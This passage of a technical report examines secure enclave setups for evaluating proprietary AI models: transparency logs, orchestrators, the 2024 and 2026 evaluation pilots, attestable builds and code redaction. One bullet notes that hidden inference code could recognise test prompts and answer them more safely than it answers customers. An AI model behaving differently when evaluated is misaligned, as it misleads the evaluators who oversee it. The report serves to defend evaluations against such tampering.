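Verification was quick in Rudy's tests, and each party can run the software on its own computer, so the parties have little reason to outsource it. An outside authority is most useful for reviewing the code, which takes far more time and expertise.

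### What a public log adds

An authority could approve one measurement openly and another in secret for a single victim. A transparency log, a public record to which entries can be added but not altered or removed, makes this harder. Websites' security certificates already have such logs, with more than 10 billion entries by 2023. Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues propose one for enclave code:

1. A software provider signs a statement approving a measurement.
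2. The log checks the statement against its rules, adds it and returns a receipt.
3. The enclave presents the statement and the receipt with its attestation report.
4. The user's software refuses to connect unless all three are valid and refer to the same measurement.

The receipt is short because the log arranges its entries in a Merkle tree, a structure that combines hashes in pairs until one is left. With four entries whose hashes are h_1 to h_4,

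h_12 = H(h_1 || h_2)

h_34 = H(h_3 || h_4)

root = H(h_12 || h_34)

The log signs the root. A receipt for the third entry contains the signed root, h_4 and h_12. Anyone who has that entry can compute h_3, then h_34, then the root, and check that it matches the signed root. In a log with a million entries, each receipt would need only about 20 hashes.

Suppose the owner, perhaps under pressure from a government, builds a version of its model server that copies every prompt to a third party. It signs this version as a security update and uses it only for one evaluator. The scores look normal and the signatures are genuine. If the evaluator's compartment requires a receipt from the public log, the owner has to record the malicious version's measurement there. An auditor who later questions the extra version will have the owner's signature as evidence.

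The log doesn't show that anyone has read the code. The Trusted Computing Group acknowledges this and says the log's value is in stopping an operator from deploying a malicious program and hiding it. If nobody looks at the extra entry, the attack succeeds. An entry that contains only a hash also gives an investigator little to work with, so Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues suggest the log could require the provider to leave a copy of the built program with someone the provider doesn't control.

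Detection may also come too late. A cloud service with millions of users can lose them after a scandal, so it has a reputation to protect. But an evaluator can't make leaked prompts secret again, and an owner can't recall stolen weights. For them, a log is mainly a deterrent and a source of evidence for a contract dispute, so they still need a review before the upload.

Receipts can help show whether an old approval is still current, which neither a signature nor a log entry can show alone. A provider can give its statements an expiry date, or the log can certify that no newer statement has replaced a given one. For example, a receipt might show that the provider registered a version three months ago and that it was still the latest yesterday.

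The log also helps keep the authority accountable. *Confidential Computing Transparency* (2024) argues that open-source code and professional audits reduce the need for trust but aren't enough, because the people who write or review the code should also be accountable. If auditors have to register every approval, they can't later deny having approved a program that turned out to leak data.

### Who could be the authority

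Professional auditors are the obvious choice of outside authority for competing companies. *Confidential Computing Transparency* mentions a published audit of Amazon's Nitro system as an example of existing vendor practice. Laurie, Santoro and colleagues (2026), in *A Standard for Claiming Transparency and Falsifiability*, propose a common format in which a provider would describe its protections and link to the evidence. An outside evaluator would then check the evidence and use its own criteria to approve or reject the system. Their example of an evaluator is the App Defense Alliance, an industry security group.

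But their proposal doesn't suit secret code well. It defines five levels of transparency, and even the lowest requires the provider to publish the program's binary, so a model owner that kept its inference code private wouldn't reach it. The highest level requires a formal proof of the program's security properties. All five people behind the proposal work at Google, which an evaluator of a Google model might reasonably consider before adopting it.

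OpenMined is a non-profit with experience of both pilots, but it wrote the software that ran them and would be approving its own work. It also names Google, Microsoft and Meta among its early funders and supporters. This doesn't show bias, but a rival of those companies might object. The organisations that acted as evaluators in the pilots, such as the non-profit AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute, were parties to those evaluations, so they could be neutral only in evaluations they weren't party to. NIST, the US standards agency, is working with OpenMined on secure evaluations to inform voluntary standards. Auditors could use such standards to decide what to check, but NIST hasn't offered to approve measurements.

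Competing companies might avoid the problem by each choosing an auditor and requiring both auditors to sign. Each company would keep the veto it has under a 2-of-2 rule, and specialists would do the review. The companies would need a third auditor only to break ties, and each would then risk being outvoted.

None of these proposals names an authority that two rival states would both accept. The Trusted Computing Group concludes that an unexplained hash offers no meaningful protection when a state forces a cloud provider to deploy compromised software. A state could put the same pressure on an auditor within its reach. The two states could do without an outside authority by both signing a policy, with each appointing its own reviewers and refusing to proceed until both teams had signed. A public log would let each state see what the other had approved.

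## Whether a neutral enclave should run the exchange

After the model owner and the evaluator agree on the accepted measurements, some program still has to start the job, carry prompts and answers between the parties, and release the score. The parties can put everything in one shared enclave that both approve, or use two compartments that attest to each other directly. They can also add a neutral orchestrator, a separate enclave between the compartments that runs code both parties have approved to do this work. All the known pilots used a shared enclave, so the arguments about an orchestrator rest mainly on reasoning rather than evidence from use.

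### Counting the checks

A shared enclave needs two one-way checks, one by the owner and one by the evaluator.

With two compartments, each party checks its own compartment, and the compartments then check each other. Imamura treats mutual attestation as two independent one-way checks, so this takes four checks. With an orchestrator, each party still checks its own compartment, and the orchestrator and each compartment check each other, for a total of six.

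For n parties, the totals are

shared enclave: n

compartments only: n + n(n − 1) = n²

compartments and an orchestrator: n + 2n = 3n

An orchestrator therefore needs more checks than direct attestation when there are two parties, the same number when there are three, and fewer when there are four or more. An evaluation can easily have a third party. In the 2026 pilot, one organisation supplied the prompts and another did the evaluation.

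The checks take little time. Thijsman and colleagues found that an AMD machine took about 4.4 milliseconds to produce one report. It handled requests one at a time, so the last of ten simultaneous requests took about 44 milliseconds. People take far longer to review a program, so the number of programs matters more than the number of checks.

With six checks, the evaluator's compartment never receives the owner's report and relies on the orchestrator to compare it with the launch policy. If the parties also want the compartments to check each other, the total rises to eight.

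### What the parties have to trust

| | One shared enclave | Two compartments | Two compartments and an orchestrator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-way checks | 2 | 4 | 6, or 8 if the compartments also check each other |
| Software to approve | The shared base and both parties' programs | Both compartments | Both compartments and the orchestrator |
| What keeps the parties' code apart | A sandbox inside the enclave | The hardware | The hardware |
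| Enclaves holding the weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Enclaves holding readable prompts | 1 | 2 | 2, or 3 if the orchestrator can read messages |
| Who can stop a running job | The enclave's host | Either compartment's host | Any of the three hosts |
| Who sees the logs | Whoever the policy allows | Each party, for its own compartment | Both parties can get the same log |
| What releases the result | The shared program | Usually the evaluator's compartment, which does the grading | The orchestrator |

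In every layout the parties must trust the chip makers, and in a shared enclave they must also trust the sandbox. Thijsman and colleagues use WebAssembly, a program format that gives code no access to files or the network unless somebody grants it. Their sandbox controls which channels a program can use but doesn't inspect what the program sends through them, so an owner's program could hide part of a prompt in an output that the policy allows. Separate compartments don't solve this either, because the owner's compartment still has to send out answers.

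A sandbox can also slow the model down. Thijsman and colleagues ran 5,000 classifications of an image of a handwritten digit. An ordinary program in an ordinary virtual machine took 2.40 seconds, and a sandboxed program in an enclave took 2.75. An unsandboxed version compiled for faster, less exact arithmetic took 1.49 seconds in an enclave, but WebAssembly doesn't allow that optimisation. They didn't test a GPU or a language model, so the slowdown for a production model server is unknown.

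Two compartments let each party choose its own hardware. *CoVault* (2022), a system for analysing personal data, runs each party in an enclave of a different, independent design, so that a flaw in one design need not compromise the others. This works well because users split their data into shares, so no single enclave needs to hold all of it. A model has to process the whole prompt, so an evaluation can't easily split its data this way.

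Separate compartments protect the owner more than the evaluator. An attacker who breaks into the evaluator's compartment gets the prompts and answers but not the weights, while one who breaks into the owner's gets both the weights and the prompts. The prompts are therefore exposed to flaws in two enclaves instead of one, and using different chips makes it more likely that at least one enclave has a serious flaw. Schnabl and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in running the same audit on several makers' hardware. Matching results would be more convincing, but one broken enclave would be enough to leak the model or the tests.

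*Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) argues for a single enclave in a related setting. One party owns the input and the other owns a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that specialises a general model. Both parties check the same enclave and the key for their connection to it. The first party then releases its input, and the second releases the key that decrypts the adapter. Neither needs a third party to hold its key or vouch for the enclave.

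### What the host can do

Trask and colleagues give the host of a shared enclave only the power to turn it off. Thijsman and colleagues assume the host can also pause the virtual machine, choose when it runs, and delay or suppress its network messages. None of these powers lets the host read the weights or the prompts, but they can still affect the evaluation.

If the host switches the enclave off, the run ends and the memory key disappears. A new enclave starts empty, so both parties have to upload their secrets again. This prevents a host from secretly repeating the test until it gets a better score, provided people control the uploads. An automatic service that releases secrets to any approved enclave would remove this protection.

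Pausing is harder to notice because an enclave without a trusted clock can't detect that it has been suspended, even for a month. The prompts stay in its encrypted memory throughout, which gives an attacker more time to find a flaw in the chip. The evaluator can set a time limit on its own computer and treat a late run as failed, but it can't make the host delete anything.

Control of the network also lets a host interfere with the release of results. Suppose the owner is the host and the policy sends the score to both parties. The owner could read its copy, see that the model did badly, and cut the connection before the evaluator's copy leaves. The program could instead send the evaluator's copy first and wait for a signed receipt before sending the owner's, but one party always has to go second, and the evaluator might keep the score and withhold the receipt.

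An orchestrator doesn't prevent an unfair shutdown if one of the parties hosts it, because the host could still block a message even though the code is neutral. A neutral organisation would have to host the orchestrator, and it could host a shared enclave instead. The design of the 2024 pilot allowed either party or an outside provider to run the enclave. Concern about an unfair shutdown is therefore a reason to choose a neutral host, but doesn't by itself justify adding another enclave.

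With two compartments, each party can host its own, and either can then stop the job even after the other has uploaded its secrets. Running an orchestrator on a third machine adds another host that can stop the job. In any layout, either party can stop the job before the upload by withholding its approval or its secrets.

### The case for an orchestrator

Without an orchestrator, each side depends on the other's compartment to follow the agreed sequence. For example, the owner's compartment must refuse prompts beyond the agreed limit, and the evaluator's compartment must send out only the total score. Each party therefore has to review these rules in code the other party wrote, where they may be mixed in with thousands of unrelated lines.

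An orchestrator would put the rules in one fairly small program:

1. It checks both compartments against the launch policy.
2. It has the owner's compartment load the weights and report their hash, and compares the hash with the policy.
3. It forwards prompts up to the agreed limit and returns the answers for grading.
4. It checks that the result has the agreed form and sends it to the listed recipients.
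5. It tells both compartments to erase their data and shut down.

The "Attestation Agent" of Thijsman and colleagues shows what such a program could look like, although it runs inside a shared enclave. When a participant submits a program, the agent quarantines it and compares the permissions it requests with those in the agreed manifest. The run starts automatically once all the code and data have arrived, so neither party can begin before the other is ready. Afterward, each participant can retrieve only the outputs the manifest allows it to have.

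A separate orchestrator also limits each party's secret program to one connection. The software underneath that program can block all others, and the orchestrator can reject messages of the wrong type or length. If something goes wrong, the parties can look at one log of the whole exchange instead of arguing over two partial ones.

### The case against

The orchestrator is one more program to review, host and patch, and both parties have to approve every new version. If it fails, the evaluation stops even if both compartments are still working.

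The neutral enclave may also be larger than it sounds. Thijsman and colleagues' agent is a Python web service that calls several other tools and runs on a full Ubuntu system. The parties have to trust all of this, not just the agent's own code. For simplicity, the prototype also leaves out encrypted connections and doesn't verify who submits a program or requests a result. A version that handles real secrets would need both.

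An orchestrator that enforces rules about content has to read the messages, so the prompts and answers become readable in a third enclave. The compartments could encrypt messages to each other and use the orchestrator only as a relay, but then they would need to verify each other directly. The orchestrator could still count messages, but it couldn't check whether the final one contains a score or a full set of answers.

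An orchestrator also doesn't reduce what the owner's compartment receives, which still includes every prompt. A well-ordered exchange doesn't prevent the compartment's program from saving those prompts. The orchestrator can instruct a compartment to erase its data, but only the compartment's own code can carry this out.

Two compartments can also get most of the benefits without a third enclave. Both can start from the same open-source base, which enforces the order of steps and the message limits, with each party's own program running above it in a sandbox. The parties then review the rules once, just as they would with an orchestrator. To get a common log, each compartment can update a running hash after every message:

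t_i = H(t_{i−1} || m_i)

Here m_i is the i-th message and t_i is the hash after it. If the two compartments sign the same final hash, they saw the same messages in the same order. If the final hashes differ, the parties can compare earlier ones to find where the records diverged. Neither compartment has to log prompts for this.

This design leaves open which compartment should release the result. The evaluator's compartment normally does the grading, so the owner has to rely on that compartment's code to report the score correctly and send the owner a copy. The shared base can release the result if the policy requires it, but it can't verify that the grader calculated the score correctly. An orchestrator couldn't verify this either unless it did the grading itself.

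### The 2024 pilot

In the 2024 pilot, the UK AI Safety Institute, OpenMined and the AI developer Anthropic used a shared enclave to run GPT-2 on five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public dataset of biology questions and answers.

Anthropic and the institute each ran an ordinary server, which OpenMined calls a "Datasite", to hold its own asset and a made-up version of it. The shared enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Only one of the pilot's three sites was therefore an enclave, and the two Datasites didn't attest to each other.

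A researcher could write evaluation code using the made-up versions. Once both organisations had approved the code, the Datasites sent the real assets to the enclave over an encrypted channel. The enclave returned the results and then shut down. Both organisations could review a log of all the actions recorded in the project.

Trask and colleagues measured 28 minutes for the whole process, of which transfer and computation took only 71 seconds, or about 4%. Beers and Toner write that the evaluation took "under two hours" once the model and dataset were in the enclave. That is consistent with 71 seconds, but it seems to be a loose upper limit. Beers and Toner also cite Trask and colleagues as their source for the pilot, so the detailed timings are better to use.

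Those timings leave out some of the work. Each organisation first had to set up a cluster of at least two machines, and the parties had to change firewall rules to connect the three sites. Trask and colleagues also wanted to assess how long internal approvals took, but they give no figure.

The pilot suggests that a neutral orchestrator would add to the task that already takes the most work, which is getting people to agree on code. This extra work would be smaller if many evaluations used the same orchestrator, because a party that had already approved it would only need to review changes.

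### The 2026 pilot

In August 2026, Google DeepMind and its partners announced the first such evaluations with a proprietary model. The non-profit AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime, and came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second evaluation with its own private prompts, meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

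The enclave was a virtual machine in Google's cloud, protected by Intel's TDX and equipped with one H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. It ran OpenMined's PySyft software and Google's model server. Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps:

1. The owner prepares its weights and inference code, the evaluator prepares its prompts and evaluation code, and they confirm that they want to work together.
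2. One party launches the enclave and pays for it.
3. Each party asks the enclave for a signed hash of its software.
4. If their programs need to fit together closely, the parties exchange mock versions to develop against.
5. Each party uploads its code and secrets.
6. Each party reviews the other's code, possibly with parts redacted, and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the approved code and releases the result to one or both parties, as they have agreed.

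The secrets enter the enclave in step 5, but the parties don't approve the code until step 6. In between, they rely on PySyft to keep the secrets apart and to run nothing without both approvals. PySyft therefore already does much of an orchestrator's job from inside the shared enclave. The two pilots give some evidence that organisations will accept a neutral program in this role, but they don't show that the program needs its own enclave.

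The machine was in Google's cloud, so Google could have stopped the run no matter who had launched the enclave. AVERI relied on Google for verification and accepted that it could not inspect all the code. OpenMined reports that Google could not see the prompts or the model's responses, and that neither evaluator could see the weights.

AVERI decrypted the answers itself, and its staff graded them. The enclave protected the questions and the model, but attestation didn't cover the grading, so Google had to trust AVERI's judgement. This is simpler than running secret grading code beside the model, but it gives the evaluator full answers instead of just a score, which an owner might refuse for a more dangerous model.

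The organisations published the method but no safety score. According to MINT Research's *AVERI tested Gemini on prompts Google was never allowed to see*, AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and a few figures. The technical report by Trask and colleagues doesn't give the number of prompts, the running time or the cost. Its figure of less than 5% overhead comes from NVIDIA's earlier tests of the H100, not from the pilot.

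The pilot is much better evidence than the 2024 test, because both sides had real secrets to lose. But Flash-Lite was the smallest and cheapest model in its family, had been generally available for a year, and fit on one GPU. Trask and colleagues name encrypted clusters of many machines as the next step. Such a cluster would be several enclaves that have to trust one another, even if the parties thought of it as one shared environment.

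### The Attestable Audits prototype

Schnabl and colleagues also use one shared enclave, but their design publishes the result. The owner and the auditor each check the enclave, then the owner sends it the encrypted model and the auditor sends it the encrypted tests. The enclave runs the tests in a sandbox, hashes the model and the tests, and requests a second attestation report that links those hashes to the result. It then puts the result and the report in a public log and shuts down.

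The second report lets outsiders check which model and tests produced a score. In the published pseudocode, however, it contains only the hashes of the model and the tests, so somebody could attach it to a different score. An implementation should also include a hash of the result.

A later protocol lets a user confirm that a deployed model is the one that passed the audit. The enclave running the model hashes it and stops if the hash doesn't match the audit record. Neither AI pilot tested anything like this.

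The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no GPU. It used the open model Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits per weight so that it would fit in memory. Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts for each of three tests, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic language. The model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for an uncompressed version on a GPU. Most of the cost difference came from the processor:

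| | Enclave, 4 processor cores | No enclave, 4 processor cores | No enclave, GPU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |

By the prices in Schnabl and colleagues' table, the enclave run cost about 48 times as much as the GPU run. Their summary gives the cost as 2.2 times that of CPU inference and 21.7 times that of GPU inference. The 2.2 is the price in the enclave divided by the price on the same number of cores without one, but the 21.7 compares CPU inference outside the enclave with GPU inference.

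Memory protection accounts for very little of this difference. The enclave made the model only 10% slower than on the same number of unprotected cores. The price doubled because the prototype needed a larger machine to provide those four cores. Nearly all the remaining difference came from using a CPU instead of a GPU.

### What GPU enclaves change

Schnabl and colleagues expected that a production version with a protected GPU might cost five times as much as ordinary inference. The survey *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) cites later measurements in which protected H100s lost 4–8% of their throughput, a loss that shrinks when the GPU handles more requests at once. If a protected GPU cost the same per hour as an ordinary one, this would raise the GPU price in the table from $0.12 to about $0.13. The actual price would depend on the GPU and the cloud provider, but the 48-fold difference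 would disappear.

*Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) shows, however, that enclaves on Intel processors with AMX, a set of instructions for matrix arithmetic, can be more cost-efficient than protected H100 GPUs. The cost of the Nitro prototype therefore reflects its particular hardware as well as its lack of a GPU.

Schnabl and colleagues also noted that protected GPUs couldn't yet work together, which limited the size of the model. Newer hardware removes this limit within one machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that encrypts the links between the processor and the GPUs, and between the GPUs.

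The parties have little reason to choose a layout for its speed. Running the model takes nearly all the computation, and it needs the same GPUs in a shared enclave or a separate compartment. Prompts and answers are short. At roughly four bytes per token, 10,000 answers of 500 tokens come to about 20 MB, which two compartments can encrypt and exchange in seconds.

### The layouts without a pilot

No known pilot between a model owner and an evaluator has used two mutually attesting compartments, with or without an orchestrator. Imamura suggested a similar arrangement for AI agents whose models and tools come from providers that don't trust each other, but tested only small demonstration programs. TLSLatch shows that the connection is practical, but it doesn't show whether two organisations could agree on the programs at either end.

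More evaluations may follow from NIST's work with OpenMined, although NIST's *Announcement* (2026) doesn't specify how the two will arrange the enclaves.

Until somebody pilots the alternatives, a shared enclave is the sensible default for two parties willing to run their code on one machine. Two compartments are worth the extra checks if the owner wants hardware to separate the weights from the evaluator's code, or if each party insists on hosting its own program. A separate orchestrator makes more sense with four or more parties, or when many evaluations can reuse it. Two parties planning a single evaluation would probably do better to put the same rules in a shared base and use the time saved to review the program that receives the prompts.

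## Whether a party can approve code it is not allowed to read

The evaluator most needs to review the program that receives its prompts, but the model owner may treat that program as a trade secret. The owner has the same problem if the evaluator's grading code is secret. Neither can judge hidden code from its measurement, because a program that copies every prompt to a third party has a hash just as a harmless program does. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) traces this point to a 2004 paper by Sadeghi and Stüble. If a developer discloses only the expected measurement, the other party can confirm that "something with this digest" is running, but has to trust the developer about everything else.

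Much of the disagreement over who should supply the accepted measurements comes from the problem of approving code that one party isn't allowed to read. Imamura's recursion method rules out hidden code, while MAGE allows it but requires the evaluator to approve a measurement it can't interpret. A jointly signed policy gives the evaluator a veto but no basis for deciding when to use it. An outside authority helps only if the owner lets it read the code.

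The parties can reduce the problem by keeping secrets out of the code. In one of Imamura's examples, the server is open source, so the evaluator can read all the code that handles its prompts. The server loads secret weights and attests to their hash. The owner of a frontier model may refuse to open-source its inference code, because the code can reveal the model's architecture and the engineering that makes it fast.

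### Rebuilding from public source

A reproducible build always produces bit-identical output from the same source, so anyone with the source can recompute the measurement. If the result matches the measurement in the attestation report, the evaluator knows that the enclave is running that source and can judge the code by reading it.

Ordinary builds are rarely reproducible. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins et al., 2025) lists timestamps, file order, folder names and uninitialised memory among the things that can change the output. Every library the program depends on must also build identically. Debian, a large Linux distribution, took twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. The share of its packages that didn't rebuild identically fell from 6.1% in the 2017 release to 2.0% in the 2023 release, and those that remain are probably the hardest to fix.

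Some deployed enclaves have reproducible builds. Trail of Bits' *Enhancing trust for SGX enclaves* (2024) analysed two of these enclaves, one from the messaging app Signal and one from the payment company MobileCoin. A model server in a confidential virtual machine is harder to rebuild, because it also needs an operating system and GPU drivers.

*Bitwise-Reproducible Kernel Builds for the WhatsApp TEE* (Lilly, 2026) describes some progress Meta has made toward reproducible builds of the operating system for WhatsApp's enclaves. Lilly built the Linux kernel twice, hashed every compiled file, and traced each mismatch to a cause, such as a timestamp or the name of the user who ran the build. After many rounds of fixes, all of the roughly 4,800 files matched, as did the finished kernels. However, Lilly used the standard Linux kernel, without Meta's production patches, and had to turn off some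 features, including the signing of kernel modules. The next step is to make the production kernel reproducible.

If hidden code is part of the same measured image as the open-source code, an outsider can't reproduce the image's hash, even if everything else is public. Putting the hidden code in a separate container, with its own hash in the launch policy, avoids this problem and limits what the evaluator can't check.

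### Letting an enclave do the build

Hidden source can still have a verifiable link to the program that runs. Hugenroth and colleagues propose an "attestable build", in which an enclave compiles the code and certifies the result:

1. A fresh enclave starts from a public image. A small program inside it, the Enclave Client, opens a sandbox for the build.
2. The sandbox downloads the source and the build instructions, and reports their hash to the Enclave Client.
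3. The build runs in the sandbox, which then reports the hash of the finished program.
4. The Enclave Client requests an attestation report covering the enclave's own image and both hashes.
5. The developer publishes the program with this report, and a public log records the report.

The order of steps 2 and 3 matters because build instructions can run any code. A malicious script could try to replace the source hash with the hash of a harmless version. The Enclave Client therefore accepts the source hash only once, before any of the developer's instructions run.

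The build doesn't have to be deterministic, because nobody needs to repeat it. Hugenroth and colleagues built eleven projects this way on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, including the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and five Debian packages that still don't rebuild identically. None of the projects' source code needed changes. They compared an ordinary sandbox and a hardened one with a baseline outside the enclave:

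| | Outside the enclave | Enclave, ordinary sandbox | Enclave, hardened sandbox |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NeoVim, a text editor | 184.9 s | 167.3 s | 311.7 s |
| Clang | 54 min | 63 min | 79 min |
| All eleven projects | 1 h 22 min | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 14 min |

Total build time rose by 14% with the ordinary sandbox and 62% with the hardened one, although the paper's introduction gives the second figure as "up to 68%". Starting an enclave took another 42 seconds on average. NeoVim probably built faster in the enclave because all its files were in memory. These delays are small for a program that the owner builds once and uses for many evaluations.

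Hugenroth and colleagues note that enclaves can keep the source secret, though this wasn't one of their goals. The owner could then give the evaluator a certificate that a program with a particular hash was built from source with another hash. The evaluator would know that the owner hadn't altered the program after the build, but not what the source does. An owner could get a genuine certificate even for a server that copies prompts.

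The evaluator also has to trust the enclave that did the build, including its compiler. Hugenroth and colleagues recommend a reproducible build for that enclave's first image, and *Kettle* (2026) describes a later system that does this for every release. Another safeguard is running the same reproducible build in enclaves from several chip makers. If the outputs match, the evaluator needs only one of those makers to be honest.

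An attestable build would remove the slow run-time rebuild from Imamura's recursion method, but could add another hardware maker to trust if the building enclave used a different chip. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) proposes a cryptographic proof that a given compiler turned given source into a binary. This would avoid having to trust any hardware, but Imamura considers general-purpose proofs of this kind impractical for a computation as large as a software build.

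### Letting an enclave inspect the source

*Attestable Audit* adds a second enclave that runs automated checks on the hidden source and signs the findings. Let S be the source and B the program built from it. The evaluator receives three reports:

building enclave: H(S), m_B

auditing enclave: H(S), the audit settings, the findings

running enclave: m

The evaluator accepts the program if both copies of H(S) match and m = m_B. It also compares a hash of the build settings, so the owner can't have one configuration audited and run another. The findings then apply to the program that will receive the prompts, even though the evaluator has seen neither S nor B. The building and auditing enclaves must run public software, or the evaluator would still be trusting code it can't read.

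The evaluator's conclusions depend on the type of check. A formal proof can establish that a property holds under stated assumptions. Fuzzing, which feeds a program many generated inputs, shows only that nothing failed during the test. The most useful check for an evaluator would probably trace whether anything derived from the prompts can reach an output that the policy doesn't allow.

The owner could run twenty audits and show only the favourable one. Imamura therefore advises the party relying on the audit to specify the settings in advance, and the launch policy could include them. Imamura also recommends a neutral host for both enclaves, since a developer with physical access to the machine might be able to forge a certificate.

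The prototype takes a Python script, checks its syntax, and runs Bandit, a scanner for common security mistakes, inside an SGX enclave. This is far from a test of a model server. The prototype produces a signed finding but doesn't demonstrate the full chain from source to running program. Bandit also might not detect a leak that an owner had disguised. Imamura suggests that an AI model could review the source inside a GPU enclave, which might come closer to a human reading, but hasn't tested this.

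### Redaction with an allowlist

Trask and colleagues suggest that the owner show most of its code and redact the sensitive sections. They observe that even a secret program consists of smaller functions, the smallest of which are not secret. A model's inference code, for example, might be a long series of calls to PyTorch or JAX, two open-source machine-learning libraries. The order of the calls may be valuable, but a function that adds two arrays of numbers is not a trade secret and sends nothing over the network.

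The parties agree on an allowlist of methods that the redacted sections may call. A tool called syft-restrict checks that those sections call nothing else, and the evaluator receives the visible code with an attestation of the result. If the checker and the allowlist are sound, the evaluator can conclude that the redacted sections don't send its prompts out of the enclave. The evaluator can redact its grading code in the same way, but its allowlist must also exclude methods that could leak the weights.

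This is more useful than a bare hash because it restricts what the hidden code can do. An older proposal, *In Enclave Verification of Privacy Compliance*, had the similar aim of checking a proprietary program against a data owner's privacy rules without exposing the program's code.

Redaction leaves three gaps:

- **The returned values.** A hidden section has to return something, and it could hide part of a prompt there. The visible code and the launch policy determine whether the owner ever receives it.
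- **Whether the test is fair.** Hidden code made entirely of harmless arithmetic could still recognise test prompts and give safer answers to them. An allowlist protects the prompts but doesn't show that the model behaves the same way for customers.
- **The checker.** Python programs can look up a method by name while running, so a scan of the visible method names isn't enough. Some methods that load saved files can also run code stored in those files. Each allowlist entry is safe only if everything it calls is safe too.

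Trask and colleagues explain how redaction should work but report no attempts to defeat syft-restrict. Until somebody tries, an evaluator has little evidence of how hard it is to bypass.

### A reviewer sworn to secrecy

The evaluator could instead appoint a specialist the owner accepts. The specialist would sign a confidentiality agreement, read the source on the owner's premises, and report only whether it meets agreed requirements. A person can notice suspicious logic that no automated rule covers and ask the owner's engineers to explain it.

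The approval must still be tied to the program that runs. Hugenroth and colleagues note that audit reports generally refer to a version of the source, not the hash of the shipped program. An owner could therefore show the reviewer clean source and deploy something else. With an attestable build, the reviewer could sign the source hash H(S), and the certificate would link that hash to the measurement. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest publishing such signed approvals in the same log as the builds, perhaps with a link to the standard the auditor applied.

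The evaluator can then conclude that a known person read the source behind this measurement and found no leak. It can't check the reviewer's reasoning, because the reviewer isn't allowed to disclose the code that supports it. The reviewer also has to look at every new version. This is probably the most practical option for a complicated model server, provided the reviewer has enough time and doesn't depend on the owner for future work.

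In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) considers a public agency that scores grant applications with a secret model and rubric. The agency signs a list of approved hashes when it adopts the policy and puts the list in a public log. Applicants can't read the rubric, but an auditor can confirm that the agency didn't switch to another afterward. Bicakci warns that the agency has a conflict of interest if it also maintains the list, and would prefer an independent body to hold it.

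A model owner could get the same assurance about hidden grading code. If the evaluator commits to the grader's hash before the test, the owner knows that the evaluator didn't change the grading after seeing the answers. If rivals' evaluations use the same hash, the owner also knows that rivals faced the same grader. Neither fact shows that the grader is fair, a limit Bicakci also notes for the rubric.

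### The gaps in the 2026 pilot

The pilot with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was supposed to rely on inspection and allowlisted redaction. That would have required Google's inference code to use only layers found in open-source libraries. The project team decided that replacing Google's proprietary methods would take too much engineering work. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, not all the code could be inspected or allowlisted. They told AVERI this, and AVERI accepted the arrangement.

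Isaac and colleagues announced that the system could cryptographically verify that the prompts and the model both stayed private. The cryptography identified the software in the enclave, but for the proprietary methods, concluding that this software kept the prompts private also required trusting Google, the company the pilot was meant to protect the prompts from. There is no sign that anything leaked. AVERI's consent shows that an informed evaluator may accept some hidden code in a pilot, but it doesn't show that AVERI could verify that code.

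The operating system, a Google image called Confidential Space, was a separate problem. Google publishes reference values for the image, but outsiders can't rebuild it with the same hash because it contains signatures made with Google's private keys. Google can't publish the keys, since anyone could then sign a malicious image. Many signature methods also use a fresh random number each time, so even the key holder might not get the same image twice.

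AVERI could still confirm that the enclave ran an image Google had published and that others had found the build process sound, but it couldn't confirm for itself that the image was built from the public source. Trask and colleagues say the method calls for a reproducible build of every layer above the chip's firmware, so the pilot didn't meet their own standard.

This second gap looks easier to close. Google could publish the signatures as separate files. Someone rebuilding the image would compile the unsigned parts, check that the signatures were valid for them, and insert the signatures to get the full image. Google could also use an attestable build, with the signing key available only inside the enclave that runs the build.

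### Evidence that would settle the question

A model owner could show how much of a production model server outsiders can verify by measuring the secret parts separately and publishing everything else, including the operating system, drivers and non-secret server code. Two outside groups would then rebuild the public part and compare its measurements with the attestation report of a server in production. If the values matched, evaluators would know which code they still had to take on trust. If the secret part were tiny, redaction or a specialist's review would be much easier.

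To test the redaction checker, attackers should receive it and the allowlist, then try to write redacted code that gets a planted prompt out of the enclave. They should try looking up forbidden methods at run time, loading files that contain code, and writing data where another program will send it on. They should also try hiding the prompt in a permitted output, because a checker that blocks every forbidden call could still miss that.

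## Who may change the policy, and what happens when a component is patched

An evaluator may spend weeks reviewing a model server, but the approval covers only one build. If someone finds a security flaw in that build, the owner has to replace it with one that nobody has approved. A policy that lists exact measurements stops the owner from secretly installing a server that copies prompts, but it also blocks an urgent fix. If the parties loosen the policy to allow fixes, whoever writes them can also make other changes.

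The problem arises even when everyone is honest. Organisations update their software at different times, which OpenMined lists among the practical problems that academic work on privacy technology has largely overlooked.

### Three rules for accepting a new version

Under a pinned-hash rule, a compartment accepts only a peer whose measurement, m, equals the agreed value, m_1. A signer rule accepts any program signed with a particular key, K, if its security version, v, is high enough. Under a joint rule, the measurement has to be in a launch policy, P_n, that both parties have signed, and the policy's version number, n, has to be high enough:

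pinned: m = m_1

signer: K has signed m, and v ≥ v_min

joint: P_n contains m, both parties have signed P_n, and n ≥ n_min

| | Pinned hash | Signer and minimum version | New policy signed by both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
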